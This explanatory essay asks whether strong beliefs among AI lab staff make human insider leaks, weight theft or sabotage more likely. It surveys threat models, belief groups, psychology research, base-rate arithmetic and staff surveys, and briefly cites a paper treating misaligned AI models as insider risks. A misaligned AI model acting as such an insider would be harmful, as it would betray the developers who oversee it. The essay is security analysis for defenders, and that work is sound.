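# Do strong beliefs among AI lab staff raise the risk of ideologically motivated insiders?

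## The claim and the terms needed to test it

An insider is someone, such as an employee or a contractor, whom an organisation has given access to its premises, systems or information. An insider act is a deliberate misuse of that access, such as leaking a document, copying trade secrets, damaging a system or changing it without permission. Companies that develop advanced AI have good reason to worry about insider acts because most of what they own is information. Their most valuable asset is a set of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

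Counterintelligence officers traditionally list money, ideology, coercion and ego as the reasons people turn against an employer, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. An ideologically motivated insider is one who does so mainly because of a cause or principle, and not because of money, career, coercion or a personal grievance.

The claim is that AI labs are unusually exposed to ideologically motivated insiders. Many of their staff joined, or stay, because of strong views about what AI will do to the world, and someone who thinks the future of humanity is at stake may conclude that a confidentiality agreement matters less. A belief-heavy lab is one with many staff who joined or stay because of such views. The claim is then that belief-heavy labs suffer more leaks, thefts and sabotage for a cause than they would if their staff had simply wanted a job.

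### Who makes the claim

One version of the claim appeared in the comments under *Fixing Insider Threats in the AI Supply Chain*, a forum post from October 2023. A commenter thought it likely that some employees at large labs would always disagree with their organisation's overall policy, especially on whether to release models openly, and that this creates "a higher base rate risk of insider threats". The commenter listed Google Brain, DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft Research. According to another remark in the thread, the danger lies in labs where not everyone believes that AI is dangerous.

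This argument differs slightly from the claim that strong beliefs themselves raise the risk. The commenters worry about a mismatch between employee and employer, which can arise in a lab with few fervent people and could be rare in a lab where everyone is fervent about the same thing. Anyone who blames belief itself has to show that strong conviction adds risk beyond that of ordinary disagreement with an employer.

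Security researchers also list ideology as a motive. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) drew on interviews with 32 experts, two of them specialists in insider threats, and reported general agreement that insiders are a significant source of risk. Its appendix on human intelligence (recruiting or pressuring people) mentions that disgruntled employees seeking revenge and "ideological employees serving a cause" may cooperate with an outsider because they already have an agenda.

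The same appendix explains how a recruiter could use such an agenda. A hostile intelligence service can pose as anyone and fit its story to what the employee already believes. It could tell a story about transparency to an employee who thinks the lab should be more transparent, or describe a scheme that would supposedly slow AI down to one who thinks it should advance more slowly. RAND's example of recruitment through conviction is Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba inside the US intelligence community for well over a decade. The Cubans recruited her based on her opposition to US policy in Central America. RAND's example of a paid spy is Robert Hanssen of the FBI, who claimed a purely financial motive, though people who knew him suggested others.

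RAND treats belief partly as something other people can exploit. This adds to the argument, since an employee who would never have acted alone might still act with encouragement. But the passage gives no estimate of how often this happens, and neither spy worked in AI.

Later papers cover this more briefly. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists reasons for rogue behaviour ranging from personal grievances and "misguided ideological motivations" to espionage or sabotage for foreign adversaries. In *AI Integrity*, a study of secret tampering with AI models, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) describe possible insiders as foreign recruits, ideologically motivated actors or people with personal grievances. They rate insider attacks "moderately likely" and attacks by nation-states more likely. Their insider rating covers only one family of attack and does not separate insiders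 by motive.

These passages show that people who work on lab security consider ideology a possible motive for insiders. But they are threat models, which include whatever could plausibly happen, so their mention of ideology is not evidence that it is a more common motive at an AI lab than at a bank. The Pentagon's argument about Anthropic is a variant of the claim that concerns the company's beliefs rather than those of individual staff.

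### Four groups of believers

People with "strong views about AI" disagree about nearly everything that matters here. Four groups come up most often, and each has its own temptations. The descriptions below cover only what people could take each belief to justify. Psychological research is needed to tell whether belief leads people to act at all, and surveys are needed to tell how many staff hold each view.

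Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good, and some of its members prioritize catastrophic risk from AI. An insider with these beliefs would most likely be tempted to leak information. If a company were hiding an alarming test result and publishing it might avert a disaster, someone who weighs consequences could decide that the good outweighs breaking a promise. The same reasoning could in principle justify sabotage, because it sets no fixed limit on which acts are acceptable. But it also gives the insider strong reasons not to copy the model's weights or give them to anyone, since that would spread the technology they fear. It gives them strong reasons to avoid any plot that would make like-minded colleagues lose influence inside labs if it were discovered.

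Safety pessimists think current AI development is likely to end in catastrophe. The act that would tempt them is sabotage, such as spoiling a training run or corrupting data to buy time. Stealing model weights would make no sense on their view, because letting the weights spread would make catastrophe more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) rates the risks of stolen closed weights as similar to those of openly released weights, but potentially without any of the mitigations.

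Here, an open-source advocate is someone who believes powerful AI models should be free for anyone to download and change. An insider acting on that belief would upload the weights publicly. The view is respectable in business, and *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, a 2026 newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, reports that more than 50 companies signed a letter calling open-weight models essential to US leadership in AI. Secretly selling the weights to a single buyer, or altering the model without telling its users, would go against the advocate's cause.

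Accelerationists hold that faster AI progress, with few restraints, is good for humanity. An accelerationist insider might pass a lab's techniques to outsiders to speed up the whole field, or quietly disable a safeguard that is delaying a release. Sabotaging a training run or leaking information to bring in regulators would make no sense on this view.

The labels overlap (an effective altruist can also be a safety pessimist), but they can motivate opposing acts. An open-source advocate would see uploading a model's weights as a public service, while a pessimist would see it as close to the worst possible outcome. So a lab's level of ideology can't be treated as a single quantity. Staff in a lab with several of these groups may even have a strong motive to report one another. A security team also needs to know which belief it is dealing with to decide what to guard, because insiders with one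 belief may target the weights and those with another may target the training run.

### Three versions of the claim

When people say that belief-heavy labs are at greater risk, they could mean any of these:

1. **Rate.** Belief-heavy labs have more ideological insider acts per person-year than comparable firms. (A person-year is one person employed for one year, so the measure allows for workforces of different sizes.)
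2. **Share.** Ideological acts make up a larger part of all insider acts at belief-heavy labs.
3. **Harm.** Each ideological insider act at a belief-heavy lab does more damage.

These can come apart completely. Suppose an ordinary software firm and three AI labs, all invented, each employ 10,000 people for one year.

| | Insider acts | Of which ideological | Ideological acts per 10,000 person-years | Ideological share | Average harm per ideological act |
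|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary firm | 20 | 2 | 2 | 10% | $1 million |
| Lab A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 50% | $1 million |
| Lab B | 40 | 4 | 4 | 10% | $1 million |
| Lab C | 20 | 2 | 2 | 10% | $50 million |

At Lab A, only the share version of the claim is true. Half of its insider acts are ideological, but it has no more ideological acts than the ordinary firm. The share is high because Lab A has far fewer thefts for money, possibly because it pays well. Its overall insider risk is the lowest of the four.

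Lab B fits only the rate version of the claim. It has twice as many ideological acts, but also twice as many of every other kind, which looks more like a result of weak security than of strong belief. So even if the rate claim is true, it doesn't show that belief is the cause. To show that, one would want ideological acts to rise while the other kinds stayed the same.

Lab C differs only in how much damage an insider could do. This version of the claim fits the security literature best. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes advanced AI systems as increasingly valuable targets, and therefore more likely to suffer theft of industry secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study of the techniques behind AI progress, warns that the theft or leak of such techniques could save an adversary years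 of work. A brief conversation or a diagram can be enough to convey a valuable technique, so an insider need not smuggle out terabytes of data.

But the harm at Lab C comes from the research it holds, which a thief who wanted money could also steal. Belief matters to the harm version only if ideological acts do more damage than other insider acts *at the same lab*. They might, because a thief who sells secrets usually wants to keep them scarce, whereas an open-source advocate who uploads the weights gives them to everyone and can never take them back. But they might also do less, since a person who leaks one memo to expose wrongdoing may do the company little lasting damage beyond embarrassment.

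The public record is an especially poor guide to the share version of the claim. *Fixing Insider Threats in the AI Supply Chain* explains that companies seldom report insider cases because they fear for their reputation and most jurisdictions do not require it. The cases that do become known are probably skewed towards ideological ones, since leakers with a cause usually want publicity, whereas someone stealing for money wants to avoid notice. Known cases therefore probably overstate the share of insider activity that is ideological, by an unknown amount.

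### From open dissent to sabotage

A second source of confusion is what people count. An employee who objects to what a lab is doing has a range of options, and they form a rough ladder:

1. Open dissent: disagreement under one's own name without misuse of access, such as a signed letter, a resignation or a public post.
2. Protected whistleblowing: disclosure of suspected wrongdoing to someone able to act on it, in a form that the law protects.
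3. Leaking: disclosure of confidential material to outsiders without permission or legal protection.
4. Theft: taking weights, code or secrets for one's own use or for someone else's.
5. Sabotage and unauthorised change: damaging a system, or altering it in secret.

The order reflects how far the person has departed from legitimate use of access, not how much harm results, since a leak can easily do more damage than a failed act of sabotage. Open dissent and protected whistleblowing are not insider acts, but the line between protected whistleblowing and an insider act is hard to draw because the law protects only some disclosures. The same memo might be protected if sent to a regulator but breach the person's contract if sent to a reporter.

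Official definitions do not always follow these distinctions. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a 2026 Apollo Research paper, applies US government definitions of insider risk to AI models. It classes whistleblowing that involves classified or sensitive material as potentially an unauthorised disclosure, specifically a leak. For sabotage, at the top of the ladder, the paper cites a guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency that includes noncompliance with maintenance or IT procedures. A tally built on such definitions could group whistleblowers with spies, and someone who deliberately skipped a software update with someone who wrecked a training run.

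This matters because the bottom rung, open dissent, is very large. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter also describes a letter in which more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies argued that AI development must be deliberately paced. Suppose that 1,000 of a lab's staff sign such a letter one year, and staff also leak two documents. A count of "ideological incidents" gives 1,002. The next year, management bans open letters and staff leak ten documents. The count falls to 10, even though insider acts have risen fivefold. A combined total can't answer the important question of whether open dissent replaces covert acts or leads to them.

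The same problem arises with real cases, even near the top. RAND reported in 2024 that one leading model, and perhaps two, had already leaked beyond recall. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Both statements can be true because they concern different rungs. RAND's cases were Meta's Llama, which leaked in 2023, and Miqu, a model from the French company Mistral, which leaked in 2024. Sella Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, played both down in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. Meta had been giving Llama to almost anyone who asked and planned to release it openly anyway. Mistral had shared Miqu freely with customers, and its chief executive blamed an "overenthusiastic employee" of one of them. On that account, someone who already had permission to hold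 the weights passed them on, and the number of escaped frontier models is zero or two depending on whether that counts.

### The tests for each case

A case supports the claim only if it gets through four questions, and a case can be alarming and still fail one of them.

A person with a valid password can still misuse access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat an insider who is allowed to see a technique but gives it to an unauthorised party as acting without authorisation. They also count former employees as a risk, since people remember what they learned and may share it for ideological reasons, to advance their careers or by accident. Accidental sharing doesn't count as misuse here, because an insider act is deliberate. Executives are harder to judge because, as Banerjee and Aarne observe, senior leaders can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business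 need. In those cases, it is more useful to ask who had the authority to approve the act and whether they approved it.

*Was the main motive commitment to a cause?* The best evidence is what the person said before they were caught, what they did with the material and who stood to gain. Later explanations deserve less weight, because an accused person has reason to claim a noble motive rather than a greedy one, and an employer may prefer to call someone disgruntled than principled. An employee still passes this test if a foreign intelligence service tricked them into helping a false cause, even though a state benefited. If the evidence is missing or disputed, the motive is unknown and can't count for either side.

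*Did the lab's culture contribute?* Something about the lab must have made the act more likely, beyond the person holding strong beliefs and working among others who did. For example, colleagues may have shared the belief and encouraged it, or the lab may have recruited on the strength of its mission and then given staff no way to object when it seemed to abandon that mission. An employee who brought a private conviction from outside and told nobody is evidence about that employee rather than about the lab's culture.

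*Would the act have happened elsewhere?* This question is the hardest to answer because nobody can observe what the same person would have done at a different firm, but comparing cases helps. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on hidden tampering with AI models, describes several alleged insider thefts, including former Tesla engineers accused of taking driving software to a new job with a Chinese company and a Google employee charged with taking trade secrets to start an AI company in China. Valuable code and an attractive next job are enough to explain acts like these, and many industries have both.

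The Miqu leak shows how the questions apply in practice. Someone with access to the weights seems to have misused it. The motive is unknown, because Mistral's chief executive called the anonymous uploader "overenthusiastic", which could mean devoted to open source or simply mischievous. The uploader worked for a customer, so Mistral's culture may have had little to do with the leak, even though the company strongly supports open source. Any developer that gives its weights to many customers runs the same risk, whatever its staff believe. Miqu is therefore classed as a leak with an unknown motive, and is not evidence for or against the claim.

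## Why strong belief might raise the risk, or lower it

Someone who takes a job for a cause expects the employer to serve that cause, and can feel betrayed when it stops, even if their own pay and prospects stay the same. Most of the argument that strong belief raises the risk of insider acts is based on this sense of betrayal. But belief might also lower the risk, because people who care about a mission have a reason not to damage the organisation pursuing it. The research on both effects comes from hospitals, psychology experiments, terrorism studies and espionage cases, so it can show what is plausible at an AI lab but not how often it would happen there.

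### When an employer abandons the cause

Management researchers use the term psychological contract for what employees believe they and their employer owe each other, beyond anything in writing. Most research on these contracts dealt with personal benefits such as fair pay and job security. In *Violations of principle* (2003), Thompson and Bunderson argued that the contract can also include a cause. Under an ideological contract, employees believe that the organisation owes real commitment to a principle and that they owe the organisation their help in promoting it. If the organisation abandons the principle, the direct victims are usually outsiders, such as the patients of a hospital that puts revenue first.

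At an AI lab, a safety pessimist might see a rushed release as this kind of breach, and an open-source advocate might see a decision to stop publishing weights the same way. Either could reason that the employer broke the deal first, so the confidentiality they promised as part of it no longer binds them.

Thompson and Bunderson offered a theory without data. They thought employees might work harder to "rectify the violation on moral grounds", and revenge was not their main prediction. That description would fit both a doctor who stays late for patients and one who sends the hospital's internal memos to a newspaper.

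Deng, Coyle-Shapiro and colleagues (2022), in *Serving the cause when my organization does not*, tested whether staff at a large public hospital in China responded constructively when they felt it had abandoned its medical ideals. They surveyed doctors and nurses three times, three to four weeks apart, and asked supervisors to rate their behaviour at the end. The final sample was 362 staff and 129 supervisors. Staff who felt that the hospital had abandoned its ideals brooded about it more, and this link was over twice as strong among those who identified closely with their profession. Those who brooded more tended to reflect more on their core values, and those who reflected more tended to provide extra service to patients and try to improve their professional skills.

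This chain is weak, however. The simple correlation between breach and extra service was 0.06, too small to distinguish from zero. The average breach score was only 1.65 out of 5, so few staff can have felt badly betrayed. Deng and colleagues also measured thoughts of revenge, with items such as "I wish something bad would happen to this hospital". Few people agreed, but thoughts of revenge correlated at 0.20 with ideological breach, compared with 0.11 for broken promises about pay and 0.13 for broken promises about staff wellbeing. These differences are small, but they don't suggest that people forgive an employer more easily when someone else is the victim.

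### Moral conviction and breaking rules

Psychologists distinguish strong opinions from moral convictions, which are attitudes that people connect to fundamental right and wrong. Skitka, Hanson and colleagues (2021), in *The Psychology of Moral Conviction*, reviewed research showing that people treat their moral convictions much like facts and feel obliged to act on them. People with such convictions also judge an authority more by whether it reaches the right answer than by whether it follows a fair procedure. In one experiment, participants read about a defendant who was either killed by a vigilante or executed after a fair trial. Those who were sure of the defendant's guilt thought the death equally fair either way. The procedure affected how fair participants thought the death was only when guilt was unclear. An employee who is morally certain that a model is dangerous may likewise care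 little that a review board followed its own rules before approving it.

*Moral spillovers* (Mullen and Nadler, 2008) looked at behaviour as well as judgement. Students read about the trial of a doctor charged with an illegal late-term abortion, and the researchers randomly assigned the verdict each student read. Afterwards they had to return a pen, which the researchers had secretly numbered in ultraviolet ink. When the verdict was guilty, 25% of students with a strong pro-choice conviction took the pen, compared with 4% of students without a strong moral conviction about abortion. When the verdict was not guilty, none of the pro-choice students took it, compared with 15% of the others.

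Those percentages are based on very few pens. Only 40 students in the analysis read about a guilty verdict, and the published statistics are consistent with 3 of the 12 pro-choice students taking a pen and 1 of the other 28. Across both verdicts, the same reconstruction gives 3 of 40 pro-choice students and 8 of 75 others. So the pro-choice conviction alone did not make students more likely to take a pen, but seeing it violated seems to have done so.

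In a second experiment, 106 adults tossed a coin in private and reported the result, knowing that tails would let them earn up to $2 more. Of those who had just written about someone else's immoral act, 76% reported tails, compared with 63% of those who had written about a frustrating task and 61% of those who had described an ordinary Tuesday. Only the first group's rate was significantly above the 50% expected from honest reports, but that doesn't establish that the groups differed.

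Keeping a pen or gaining $2 also doesn't advance any cause. If these results carry over to a lab, a believer who feels betrayed might become careless about rules in general. They might pad an expense claim as readily as leak a safety test, though only the leak could count as an ideologically motivated insider act.

### Outside groups

Someone who wants to leak needs a recipient. In *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, a 2015 article on US insider cases, Shaw and Sellers treat contact with groups that solicit sensitive information, such as WikiLeaks, as a risk factor. Chelsea Manning, who gave WikiLeaks a huge number of classified files in 2010, had links to hacking groups before joining the military. Manning also offered the material to two news organisations and was in touch with hackers who knew about the plan.

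Such a group can publish the files, and its members can also treat the leaker as a hero when colleagues would judge the leaker more harshly. Skitka and colleagues report that people with strong moral convictions resist majority pressure and prefer to keep their distance from those who disagree. Approval from a few like-minded outsiders might therefore matter more to them than disapproval from a whole office, although the experiments didn't involve secrets or outside groups. AI staff have more outside groups that might approve of a leak than most employees do, because effective altruism and open-source advocacy have members well beyond the labs. A recruiter of the kind RAND describes could pose as a member of one of these movements.

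### Loyalty, exit and voice

Shared belief can also tie people to an employer. *Ideological currency in psychological contracts* (2011), a study of Dutch middle managers in education, found that how well employers kept their ideological promises helped explain how much managers felt they owed in return, beyond the effect of other promises. Likewise, in the pen experiment, no student with the conviction took a pen after a verdict that supported it. A lab whose staff hold strong beliefs may therefore have unusually loyal staff while it keeps to its mission and unusually resentful ones when it seems to depart from it. Its average risk over many years could be no higher than anyone else's.

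Resentful staff have alternatives to covert action. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described how people in a declining organisation can leave (exit) or try to change it by complaining (voice). Loyalty makes them slower to leave and more inclined to speak up. Covert action becomes more tempting when exit and voice both look useless or require too much sacrifice.

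Resigning works better for some believers than for others. An accelerationist can join a faster rival, and an open-source advocate can join a company that publishes its weights. But a safety pessimist who resigns may expect the lab to train the same model anyway, with one fewer critic on staff, so pessimists have the greatest need for a way to raise objections inside the lab.

The evidence that moral conviction leads people to speak out is much stronger than the evidence that it leads them to steal. Skitka and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 39,085 cases, which found that stronger conviction went with more voting and activism, equally on the political left and right. *Social movements and collective behavior*, a review of several meta-analyses, reports a correlation of 0.36 between moral conviction or obligation and taking part in protests, based on 36 studies with 24,708 people.

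Being heard may not satisfy someone who then loses the argument. In another experiment that Skitka and colleagues describe, some participants had a say in how a group divided a donation to a charity. Participants thought it was fairer to have a say. But for those who held their views on abortion as a moral conviction, only the charity's position on abortion affected whether they thought the decision itself was fair. A lab that gives staff a channel for complaints can expect to learn about dissent earlier, but the channel won't necessarily end it.

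Colleagues can also obstruct a covert plan. Shaw and Sellers cite research on insider attacks in the financial sector, where in 31% of cases someone else, most often a coworker, had specific information about the insider's plans. Staff who care about the mission may be quicker to object to such a plan. But they may also be reluctant to report a friend whose cause they share, and Shaw and Sellers note that coworkers already hesitate to report for fear of retaliation or of ruining someone's career.

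### Wrongdoing on the employer's behalf

Strong attachment to an employer has its own risk, which is that staff may act unethically to benefit it. Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell (2010) ran two field studies of this behaviour, reported in *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company*. People who identified strongly with their organisation were more likely to behave this way if they also believed strongly in returning favours. Luan, Zhao and colleagues later pooled 67 samples with 20,957 people in *Exploring the antecedents of unethical pro-organizational behavior (UPB)*, and found that identification was among the factors linked to such behaviour. Bingham gave BYU News the example of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal, and called it a "high-mission, strong-values organization".

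An AI lab employee who thinks the world is safer with their own lab in the lead might hide an alarming test result so that a release could go ahead, or mislead a regulator, to help both humanity and the company. Tampering with the results is an insider act, and possibly an ideological one, if the employee does it behind management's back, but it is misconduct by the company if senior management approves.

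But many people who cheat for a company may do so in the hope that it will reward them. *The role of self-interest in unethical pro-organizational behavior* (2024), a meta-analysis, found an average correlation of 0.33 between unethical behaviour meant to help an organization and measures related to self-interest, against 0.09 for measures related to helping others. A security team that watches only disaffected staff will miss people who cheat for the company, whatever their motive.

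### Radical opinion and radical action

All these arguments assume that some believers eventually act. Terrorism researchers have spent decades on why so few do. McCauley and Moskalenko (2017), in *Understanding Political Radicalization*, separate what people think from what they do by placing them on two pyramids, each with most people at the bottom:

| | Opinion pyramid | Action pyramid |
|---|---|---|
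| Top | Feels a personal duty to use violence | Breaks the law and targets civilians |
| Upper middle | Thinks violence for the cause is justified | Breaks the law for the cause |
| Lower middle | Supports the cause but not violence | Takes legal political action |
| Base | Does not care about the cause | Does nothing |

People can skip levels, and a high place on either pyramid, opinion or action, doesn't imply a high place on the other. McCauley and Moskalenko base the model on the observation that 99% of people with radical ideas never act on them. In the polls they cite, about 5% of Muslims in the US and the UK, or about 50,000 adults in each country, thought suicide bombing of civilians in defence of Islam was often or sometimes justified. Perhaps hundreds took part in jihadist action. Other people take radical action without holding radical ideas, for example out of love for a friend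 or a desire for status.

Open activism also seems to differ from lawbreaking in kind, not just in degree. Moskalenko and McCauley (2009), in *Measuring Political Mobilization*, found that intentions to act legally and intentions to act illegally or violently were distinct dimensions. McCauley and Moskalenko also review a comparison of 58 terrorists with 28 non-violent Muslim radicals, which found that the non-violent radicals were more likely to have taken part in political protest. *Youth, personality and collective victimhood distinguish support for radical climate action*, a study of 1,427 people, found that radical intentions were associated with weaker belief in human-caused climate change. Moral conviction did predict those intentions, but most participants scored low on radicalism, which makes the result hard to interpret.

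The 99% figure shouldn't be applied to AI labs. Leaking a document demands far less of a person than planting a bomb, and the leaker may see it as a public service. McCauley and Moskalenko also suggest that means and opportunity may explain better than motive why so few people with radical opinions act. Most radicals lack both, whereas insiders have some of each from their first day. The proportion of believers who act could therefore be higher at a lab, though the model still gives good reason not to assume that people will act on their opinions.

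### The critical path

Shaw and Sellers worked in the opposite direction, from people who had acted back to what came before. Their critical path has four elements, which tend to build up in roughly this order:

1. Personal predispositions, such as a psychiatric disorder, poor social skills, past rule violations or risky contacts.
2. Stressors, which can be personal, professional or financial.
3. Concerning behaviour that others can see, such as security violations or arguments with coworkers.
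4. A poor response by the organisation, such as ignoring the problem or dismissing the person abruptly.

Few people with the predispositions commit an insider act, and good management can stop someone even late on the path to one. In one study, 92% of insiders who gave a foreign government restricted information had at least one bad experience at work beforehand. Dismissal can make things worse, and Shaw and Sellers cite a finding that dismissed employees carried out more than 80% of sabotage incidents against critical infrastructure information systems. One former chief information officer attacked a company's systems several years after it dismissed him, and blamed the humiliating way security staff had treated him.

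In this model, a belief about AI is at most part of the background. A lab's retreat from a safety promise could be the stressor, and a contemptuous reply to an employee's objections could be the poor response. A manager who dislikes an open letter could misapply the model by treating signing it as concerning behaviour, and then respond in just the way that makes a covert act more likely.

The model may also fit idealists badly. Shaw and Sellers write that "normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts". McCauley and Moskalenko, however, describe a rare type of lone attacker who is normal, socially connected and driven by unusual sympathy for victims of injustice. An insider like that might show few of the usual warning signs. Since the critical path comes from known cases, it would underrepresent insiders whom nobody noticed. A history of stress also proves little without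 a comparison group of equally stressed colleagues who did nothing. Martin and Mercer (2025) argue more broadly in *I'm Sorry Dave* that many established personnel security practices rest on limited evidence.

### A probability read backwards

Even if most ideological insiders held strong beliefs, it does not follow that most people with strong beliefs become insiders. Suppose a lab has 5,000 staff, 2,000 of whom hold strong views about AI. In one year, five employees commit ideologically motivated insider acts. Four of them are among the 2,000 with strong views about AI, and the fifth acts for a cause unrelated to AI.

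| | Strong views about AI | No strong views about AI | All staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 2,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| Ideological insiders | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Chance of an act in the year | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.1% |

Four of the five insiders, or 80%, held strong views about AI. To turn this into the chance that someone with strong views becomes an insider, multiply it by the overall rate of insiders and divide by the share of staff with strong views:

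0.80 × 0.001 ÷ 0.40 = 0.002, or 0.2%.

In this example, believers are six times as likely to act as other staff, but 1,996 of the 2,000 believers do nothing wrong. If the security team suspected every believer, it would be wrong about those 1,996 and might give some of them a grievance they didn't have before.

Now suppose that 4,000 of the 5,000 staff hold strong views, with the same five insiders. Believers are then 80% of both the insiders and the staff. The rate is 0.1% for believers and non-believers alike, so belief makes no difference. One can't tell these two labs apart from a list of insiders without also knowing how common the beliefs are among their colleagues. Counting only ideological insiders makes the list even less informative, because people who act for a cause nearly always believe in something.

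### Predictions for real cases

If insiders act because they believe their employer has broken its commitment to a cause, their acts should cluster after the employer visibly departs from its mission, and they should have complained about that departure before they were caught. The acts should also fit the belief, so a safety pessimist who sold model weights to a rival would be a poor example of this motive. If professional trouble matters more than belief, most cases will involve a bad review, a dispute with a manager or a dismissal, and the insider will bring up the cause late or only in their defence.

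If exit and voice (resigning and objecting openly) replace covert acts, leaks and sabotage within the same workforce should become rarer when staff can object safely and more common after management closes the channels for doing so. If open dissent is a step towards covert acts, people who sign letters should later leak more often than colleagues with similar access who never signed.

If shared belief raises the risk, there should be cases in which colleagues or a sympathetic outside group encouraged an insider to act, or knew about the act and kept quiet. If shared belief protects a lab, there should be cases in which committed colleagues talked someone out of a plan or reported it, though these are much less likely to become public. Strong identification with the employer should instead lead staff to hide or alter something to help the lab.

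## What AI lab staff believe and how they press it openly

To tell whether a belief makes people more likely to become insiders, one has to know how common it is among colleagues who do nothing wrong. Anthropic has published some figures on its own staff. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, put mostly the same questions about the future of AI to Anthropic employees and to US adults in August 2026. The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do, but very different expectations:

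| | Anthropic staff | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| Think that by 2030 AI could handle 80% or more of what they do in their job now | Over half | 5% of workers |
| Average share of their own working time they expect AI to be able to cover by 2030 | 75% | 28% among workers |
| Say a suitable task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 59% | 26% of those who use AI at work |
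| US economic growth in 2030 implied by the median person's answers | 17.1% | 5.4% |

The researchers calculated the growth figures by entering each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model.

PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean-language summary of the survey, describes the samples. Anthropic polled its staff internally and received 1,334 responses from all departments, which it did not weight. The 10,980 adults came from an online panel that people choose to join, and the researchers weighted their answers to match the US population. Depending on the question, 12% to 21% of adults answered "don't know", and the researchers left those answers out. Counting them would lower the 39% to between 31% and 34%. When the pollster repeated the survey in September, the 39% rose to 44%, which still leaves a large gap.

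*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had more than 5,000 employees by late November, so roughly a quarter of staff seem to have responded. The 91% who expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 are a share of those respondents, and people who find AI's future exciting or frightening may have been keener to answer. For a workforce of 5,000, the true figure could range from about 24%, if none of the other staff expected such a discovery, to about 98%, if all of them did, though neither extreme is realistic.

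Expecting rapid progress also doesn't commit someone to a cause. An accelerationist and a safety pessimist could both expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 but want opposite responses to it. The survey covered AI's capabilities, adoption and autonomy, the time it saves, and whether displaced workers find new jobs. Answers on those topics would not identify an effective altruist, or someone who wants to publish model weights or pause development.

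The results also do not establish that people joined or stay because of their views. Employees who use advanced AI every day may have formed these expectations on the job. Sacher and colleagues favour a similar explanation, that the two groups differ in their experience of AI. Software engineers at an ordinary firm might give similar answers, and would be a more useful comparison than the general public.

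### Effective altruism at Anthropic

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Several former employees told Nolan that the founders left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly, though some also mentioned personal conflicts. Most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism.

This reporter's account includes no count of effective altruists and describes a much smaller company. Even if Anthropic's first 200 employees had all been effective altruists and stayed, they would make up only 4% of a workforce of 5,000. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A spokesperson said that Anthropic remained true to its vision. Five people are too few to represent a workforce of thousands, but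 their account would fit a company in which committed believers are a shrinking minority.

Staff could also acquire the beliefs after joining a lab. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post article, describes how chief executive Dario Amodei leads staff with essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks jokingly known as "Dario Vision Quests". The Post's reporters thought these had established "a constellation of beliefs" at the company. If so, an insider act based on those beliefs would be partly a product of the lab's culture. However, staff who regularly hear Amodei's views don't necessarily share them.

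### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wrote that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone can understand or control. They argued that society may need the option to gain time, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on technical and governance measures that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

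The list had 1,134 signatories on the first day, 1,224 the next, and 1,324 by the time the programmer Simon Willison wrote about it on his blog. Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz quotes, divided the signatures on the first evening by the number of employees LinkedIn listed for three companies:

| Company | Staff on LinkedIn | Signatories | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,567 | 546 | 9.8% |
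| OpenAI | 10,473 | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google / DeepMind | 10,219 | 199 | 1.9% |

The Google figure is probably too high for DeepMind, its AI lab. The signatories include people from elsewhere in Google, such as a security executive in its cloud business, but the headcount of 10,219 is far too small to cover all of Google. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list saved on the first day, also includes 62 signatories from Meta. Mowshowitz noticed that xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was conspicuously missing.

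Anthropic's share was about three times OpenAI's, which fits its reputation as the lab with the most safety-minded staff. But Amodei and several other founders had signed, so Anthropic employees who signed were agreeing with their boss. The shares also depend on how word spread within each company during a single day, and employees who hadn't signed by that evening may not have seen the letter.

Management's involvement makes the letter weak evidence of dissent at OpenAI too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter and that its signatories included senior executives. The signatories asked for government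 help that their employers also wanted, and the text didn't commit any lab to slowing down.

The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that the signatories also disagreed with each other. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a deadly race and wanted companies and countries to coordinate a slowdown. Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, thought the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Their colleague Vie McCoy opposed stopping and promised "accelerationist followers" that McCoy would fight a permanent pause. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary but wanted a plan in case it was.

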